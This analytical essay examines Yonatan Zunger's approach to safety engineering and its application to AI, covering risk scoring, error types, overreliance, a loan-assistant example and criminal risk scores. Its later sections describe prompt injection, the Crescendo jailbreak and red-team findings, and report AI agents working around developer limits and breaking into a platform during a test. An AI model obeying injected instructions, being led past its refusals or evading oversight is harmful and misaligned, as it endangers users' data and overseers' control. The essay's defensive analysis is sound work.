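Most organisations would rank the items on such a list. *When, not if* (Zunger, 2022), an article for the engineering site LeadDev, described the usual method of scoring each risk for likelihood and impact, often from one to five, and multiplying the scores. In it, Zunger proposed replacing the resulting "risk budget" with a playbook for handling disasters. On the podcast, he said that multiplying suits insurers, who manage a large portfolio of risks, but is a terrible way for an engineer to manage specific ones.

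Zunger thinks likelihood is the wrong concept for common failures. He quotes Andreas Schou, a colleague at Google, who said that if something happens to one in a million people once a year, Google calls that "six times a day". Six a day is 2,190 a year, which implies about 2.2 billion users. If the cases are independent, chance will typically move the yearly total by only about 47, or 2 percent, so the failure happens regularly enough for the team to measure it.

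Very rare disasters have the opposite problem. Zunger calls the product of a very small and a very large number "statistical noise". Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion, and a team puts its chance at one in ten million a year. The product is $1,000 a year, far below the $21,900 a year that Schou's failure would cost at $10 each time. But if the true chance is a hundred times higher, the product is $100,000 and the disaster ranks above Schou's failure. If it is a hundred times lower, the product is $10. The team can't settle this from experience, because even ten years without the disaster would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a yearly chance above about one in four.

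Scoring likelihood and impact from one to five hides errors in the likelihood estimate but doesn't remove them. If each point stands for a factor of ten, a hundredfold error changes the likelihood score by two points, which can move a disaster with an impact of five from a total of 5 to 15. Multiplying the scores adds another error. A risk with scores of one and five has the same expected harm as one with scores of three and three, but the first gets a total of 5 and the second gets 9.

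Calling the estimate "noise" is still too strong, because a wide range can be enough for a decision. In the example, the expected cost is between $10 and $100,000 a year. On money alone, that is enough to justify a precaution that costs $5 a year and to reject one that costs $5 million. The estimate is too imprecise only for precautions whose cost falls within the range. Teams would do better to write down the range than to discard the estimate.

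### Limited budgets

The practical reply to Zunger is that a team can't give every risk equal attention. OWASP (2026), in the abstract of a conference talk on securing AI agents, notes that security teams have become leaner and must decide which few controls will stop the disaster they fear. The talk proposes *fault tree analysis*, in which engineers start from one disaster and work backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. A *minimal cut set* is a combination that is enough to cause the disaster, but would not be if any event were removed. If a set contains only one event, that event alone is enough, so the team knows where to start even without probabilities.

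Zunger's objection applies again once the tree includes probabilities. Two safeguards that each fail one time in a thousand will fail together one time in a million only if their failures are independent. If both run the same faulty software, they may fail together one time in a thousand.

On The BlueHat Podcast, Zunger explained how to decide when a design is good enough. The team estimates what it will cost to keep managing the remaining failures, and changes the design if that cost is unreasonable. If each of Schou's 2,190 cases took a reviewer 15 minutes, the reviews would take about 550 hours a year, less than a third of one person's job. If the same thing happened to one user in a thousand, the service would need roughly 300 reviewers, and a redesign would probably cost less.

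This test multiplies frequency by cost, which Zunger had rejected, but the multiplication is appropriate here because a team can count both numbers. The test is little help with rare disasters, since in most years they cost nothing to manage. "Have a plan" sets a minimum for them but doesn't specify how much to spend.

A more serious weakness is that the running cost, as he describes it, covers only the operator's expenses. The address book that leaks people's details to their stalkers might produce three complaints, which a reviewer could handle in an afternoon. The test gives the right answer only if the team also counts the harm to the people affected, and a company under pressure to launch has every reason to leave that out.

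### What the method inherits from system safety

Zunger calls his principles the basics that engineers learn at the start of their careers. Much of the method was already familiar in *system safety*, a discipline that began among aerospace engineers in the 1950s. Its best-known living theorist is Nancy Leveson of MIT, who co-wrote a standard investigation of the Therac-25 accidents. Zunger's principles address three complaints she makes in a set of slides on why safety efforts waste money: they start too late, cover only the technical components and assume that a system will stay the same throughout its life.

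The order of responses also predates Zunger's work. In *Basic Design for Safety Principles*, Leveson (2006) gave the "standard precedence": eliminate hazards, reduce their likelihood, control them when they occur and limit the damage. Zunger adds letting users solve the problem themselves. This suits a social network, where the user is present and often knows best what is wrong, but it would be little use to a patient receiving radiation treatment.

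Unlike Zunger, Leveson starts by treating safety as a problem of control. In her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which she develops in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), an accident happens when the people, software and organisations that should keep a system within safe limits fail to do so. This can happen even when every component works as its makers specified. Zunger's first pass, a check of what happens if each part fails, would miss such a case. His other two passes may catch it, as with the address book, but they depend on someone imagining the right attacker or victim.

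Zunger comes closer to Leveson's view when his slides advise engineers to define *safety invariants*, conditions that must always hold, and to have the system check them. On the Therac-25, an invariant could have been that the beam never runs at high current unless the tungsten target is in place. This check would have stopped the overdose whatever the cause, including causes nobody had listed. Invariants therefore help with a problem Leveson described to MIT News, that modern systems are too complex for anyone to predict all their behaviour. They are harder to write for a social network, because no sensor can detect that a comment is cruel.

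Zunger and five co-authors have turned the method into a book, InformIT's *Building Safer Technology* (2027), whose first chapter sets out four principles of safety engineering and a four-step procedure for applying them. The count matches *How to deploy AI safely*, where Zunger had already added a fourth principle to his three, which was to put them into practice by making a written safety plan. The book also has a section called "Choosing Priorities" and a template for a risk strategy, so it does cover ranking. Its sample plan is for a bank that uses AI to help decide on loans.

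## Applying the method to AI

In Microsoft's *AI safety first*, Zunger describes his team's scope as "if it involves AI, and someone or something could get hurt". That includes a model that gives bad advice and one that works perfectly for a criminal. He cites a Hong Kong company that lost $25.6 million after an employee took instructions on a video call where all the colleagues were deepfakes, realistic imitations made with AI. Other people use "AI safety" more narrowly, for the risk that powerful systems will pursue goals nobody intended. Zunger includes that risk but doesn't single it out, and most of his advice concerns more ordinary failures.

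A scope this wide needs a way to set priorities. In *Microsoft's Yonatan Zunger on Red Teaming Generative AI* (2024), an episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, Zunger described a scale for scoring answers to dangerous requests, such as how to make a biological weapon. A refusal scores zero, and information that anyone could find online scores one or two. An answer that might help with a step only experts know how to do scores three, or four if it is correct. His team lacks the expertise to judge whether such an answer is correct, so it starts contacting governments at three. The scale ranks answers by the harm they could enable and leaves out how likely anyone is to act on them, which fits his dislike of multiplying likelihood by impact.

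### Why Zunger expects errors

Zunger argues in *How to deploy AI safely* that error is intrinsic to how AI works. A language model produces text by predicting what comes next, and on The BlueHat Podcast he compared a single pass through such a model to dreaming, since nothing in it guarantees that the output is true. He lists five kinds of error, which he thinks can occur whenever a person or a machine analyses something:

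- **Bad input:** the data are wrong, so the answer is too.
- **Misinterpreted data:** the data are right but mean something different from what the analysis assumes.
- **Hallucination:** the output contains information that the source material doesn't support.
- **Omission:** the output leaves out a fact or caveat that changes the meaning.
- **Unexpected preferences:** the output gives weight to factors that the designers didn't want it to favour.

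Hallucination gets most of the attention, but it is probably the easiest of the five to look for. Zunger's remedy is to have a second model act as an editor, which attaches a source to every statement and deletes any it can't source. On the podcast he said that this is how to "eliminate fabrications", which is too strong, because the editor is also a model and will make mistakes. The check also can't find omissions, because there is no statement to look up.

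The best models of late 2026 still make mistakes on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 sets of four similar questions that most people can answer, on tasks such as counting objects in a picture. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but the researchers estimated that these models would, on average, answer all four questions in a set correctly four times each only 85.8 percent of the time.

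If a model had a 3 percent chance of error on every try, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61 percent of the time. The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in certain questions. This helps a team that tests its system thoroughly, because the weak spots stay the same. But asking the same model again is a poor check, because it may well repeat the mistake.

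Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from visual tasks. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also exposed consistent weaknesses. Kelly and colleagues picked questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so their error rates are weak evidence of how often models err in everyday use. No benchmark can prove that error is intrinsic, since a later model might not make these mistakes, but for Zunger's purposes it is enough that today's models make them.

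Zunger also says that AI is probably the wrong tool if a system must give the right answer every time. This is true of a model on its own, but not of every system that contains one. Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted progress, formally verified by computer, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A model can make any number of mistakes while looking for a proof if a reliable program rejects invalid proofs, but no such program exists for most decisions about people.

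### From hallucination to overreliance

Zunger is more worried about what people do with the errors. In *AI safety first* he writes that the number one way people get hurt by AI is by not knowing when to trust it. He calls this *overreliance*, which means trusting an AI system's output when someone should have checked it. He gives no figures for the ranking, but the focus on overreliance follows from his method. A wrong answer usually does harm only when somebody acts on it, so intervening at that moment could address all five kinds of error, whereas curing hallucination would address only one.

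Zunger distinguishes four forms of overreliance on AI. In *naive* overreliance, people assume that an answer is intelligent because it sounds intelligent. In *rushed* overreliance, they know they should check but lack the time, or have got used to clicking "accept". In *forced* overreliance, they can't check, as when a blind person uses AI to describe a room. In *motivated* overreliance, they want a particular answer and keep rephrasing the question until they get it.

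The usual warning that AI can make mistakes helps only with the naive form. People who know about the mistakes can still be in too much of a hurry to check for them, so Microsoft's *Applying security fundamentals to AI* is too optimistic in suggesting that hallucination is becoming less of a problem because people now have more realistic expectations. Zunger's advice that readers "always verify" the output has the same limitation. If designers can't dismiss an accident as user error, as he insists, they have to build a system that gives people the time and the means to check.

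### The bank-loan assistant

Zunger's worked example is a hypothetical AI tool that helps loan officers at a bank. A loan application passes through several stages, and he uses his rules to identify what could go wrong at each.

**Data.** Suppose the assistant is designed to use the average length of an applicant's continuous employment over the past five years, but receives the average length of each job. A consultant who has had ten six-month contracts in a row has been employed for 60 months, but the data shows 6 months. Even a perfect model would then get the wrong answer, although nobody entered a false number. The remedy is to define each field exactly and test the system with cases like the consultant's.

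The bank's model might invent a missed payment, omit that the applicant has since repaid a debt, or favour people with conventional careers. An editing model may catch the invented payment. To catch the other errors, the bank needs test applications for which several people have independently agreed on the right answer. If they can't agree, the criteria are unclear.

People also make such mistakes without AI. Zunger gives the example of a Facebook rule on calls for violence against groups defined by two characteristics, such as race and age. The rule prohibited these calls only if "all" of the characteristics were protected, when the word should have been "any". Age wasn't protected, so the company's training material listed a call to kill Black children as permitted. One test case would have exposed the error if the people who wrote the policy had decided the right answer beforehand.

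If the screen shows only "low risk, approve", the officer has nothing to check. Zunger warns that people often misread information that comes from a machine or another team, and he tells designers to put a lot of effort into making it clear. The assistant could show its main reasons, link each one to its source document and list what it could not find. But an officer with forty applications to get through may skip a longer page.

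**Decision.** An officer makes the final decision, but how much this protects the bank depends on how carefully the officer checks the assistant's recommendations. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A careful officer who catches nine in ten errors lets 5 through, while a rushed one who catches one in ten lets 45 through. In either case, the bank can say that it has a human in the loop. A better model doesn't necessarily solve this. If only 5 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, the officer will typically see about 200 good ones for each bad one, and will have less reason to check.

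Zunger would have experienced staff step in at a few chosen points, such as large loans, rather than have a person check every stage. He would also send a random sample of applications to several reviewers, human or AI, and pass their disagreements to someone senior. This works best if the reviewers decide before they see the assistant's recommendation. Even then, agreement shows only that they are consistent, because reviewers who all misread the consultant's employment figure will still agree. The bank could learn more by including a few applications with known errors and counting how many the officers catch.

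**Revision.** The bank will change its criteria, and its supplier will change the model. Zunger would run the test cases again each time, and keep a log of decisions to see which factors the system favours in practice. The log can't show which applicants the bank was wrong to refuse, because the bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. To find these errors, it could lend to a small random sample of people it would otherwise have narrowly refused, and accept some losses in exchange for the information.

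### Criminal risk scores

Courts face a similar problem with COMPAS, the crime-prediction software that Zunger criticised for using charges as a substitute for crimes. In a 2016 report on its use in a Florida county, ProPublica found that among defendants with no new charge within two years, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have had a higher-risk score. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

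Both statements can be true. Suppose prosecutors later charge 500 people in one group of 1,000 and 300 in another group of the same size. The software labels 600 people in the first group high-risk, and 360 of them are later charged. It labels 250 people in the second group high-risk, and 150 of them are later charged. The label is therefore correct for 60 percent of the people who receive it in each group. But the software also labels 240 of the 500 uncharged people in the first group high-risk, or 48 percent, compared with 100 of the 700 in the second, or 14 percent.

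The real scores did carry some information about who would face new charges, so the software did more than predict race. But Zunger's objection to using charges applies to both ProPublica's and Northpointe's tests. Both compared the scores with official records, which can't show how well the scores predict crime itself.

### AI as a room full of new hires

Zunger condenses much of his advice on AI into one rule. To judge whether an AI component is safe, designers should imagine replacing it with "a room full of well-intentioned but inexperienced new hires" and ask what could happen. They should then add the precautions they would take with such people. He reasons that businesses and governments already build reliable systems out of people, who are unreliable.

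The comparison works partly because models learn from human writing. On The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, Zunger described the Crescendo attack, in which someone starts with an innocent question and works step by step towards something the model should refuse. In one test, a series of individually reasonable questions led the system to write a long racist manifesto. Salespeople and con artists use the same technique on people, and psychologists call it "foot in the door".

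People also make mistakes on easy questions. The human testers for *Humanity's First Exam*, working alone and without tools, got 90.8 percent right on the 136 original questions, one from each set. This figure overstates their accuracy, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of the four testers answered correctly. The best models scored higher, so a bank can't assume that a human checker will be more accurate than the assistant.

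But the comparison with new hires fails in some ways. Copies of one model are likely to repeat the same mistake, so Zunger's advice to put "multiple sets of (AI or human) eyes" on important decisions works better with people or different models than with copies of one. A bigger difference is *prompt injection*, in which text hidden in a model's input makes it follow someone else's instructions. *Applying security fundamentals to AI* gives the example of job applicants who write in white text on a white page that the reader must describe them as an excellent fit. A new hire who found the sentence would laugh at it or reject the applicant, but a model may obey. A loan applicant could try the same trick, and a bank that planned only for the mistakes of inexperienced staff would probably miss it. Microsoft therefore recommends treating AI as software too. Ordinary code, never the model, should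 decide what data the model may see, and the model should have only the capabilities it needs.

Tests of real products show why both views are necessary. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which Zunger co-wrote, describes more than 80 operations by Microsoft's red team. The testers play both attackers and ordinary users who run into failures by accident. They found that simple tricks often worked at least as well as sophisticated mathematical attacks. One model that could read images usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when the testers wrote the same kind of request on a picture.

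In another operation, the testers used prompts in a less common language to find out which internal functions a system had. They then used prompt injection to make it write a script that ran those functions and extracted private user data. A test of the model alone would have missed this, because the damage depended on what the rest of the system let the script do. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how often attacks succeeded overall or how well the fixes worked, so the paper supports testing whole systems more than it shows how safe Microsoft's products are.

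### Agents that are neither inexperienced nor obedient

More seriously, the rule assumes a well-meaning beginner, whose employer would usually plan for honest mistakes but not for a break-in. AI agents, models that can take actions as well as answer questions, now do expert work in mathematics and programming, and some have worked around the limits their developers set. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test.

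Zunger's employer, Microsoft, has changed its language accordingly. *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company introduced tools that treat AI agents as insider threats, a term security teams use for people who may misuse their legitimate access. According to *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* (Bishop, 2026), the tools assess the risk from each agent and can stop it from making changes, shut it down or require a person to intervene.

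Zunger gave his best reply before these events, in *Security and Agentic AI* (2025), an interview on the podcast Afternoon Cyber Tea. He said that the more an AI "deputy" can do, the more an adversary can accomplish by confusing it, and that agents can do just as much damage on their own. He would give each agent its own identity and only the access it needs, and monitor what it does. He would also extend its freedom gradually, from making suggestions to taking actions, as people gain confidence in it.

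Much of this works whatever the agent's intentions. An agent that can't reach the payment system can't misuse it, whether it is confused, deceived or pursuing some goal of its own. More capable models need these precautions too. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that larger models tend to follow instructions better, which can also make them more susceptible to malicious ones. The new-hire rule is still useful for finding honest mistakes, but designers should also ask what a capable and dishonest employee could do in the same position. Banks already ask this about their staff, which is why large payments often need two signatures.

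Extending trust gradually is harder to defend. An agent that has a good record on small tasks, with little power and close supervision, may behave differently when it has more power or can avoid monitoring. Zunger's plan also relies on "more experienced eyes" at important moments. A bank can ask a senior officer to review a difficult loan, but an agent may write software that nobody on the team fully understands. Zunger calls this position forced overreliance, and the team then has to find a way to test the software independently or limit what it can do.
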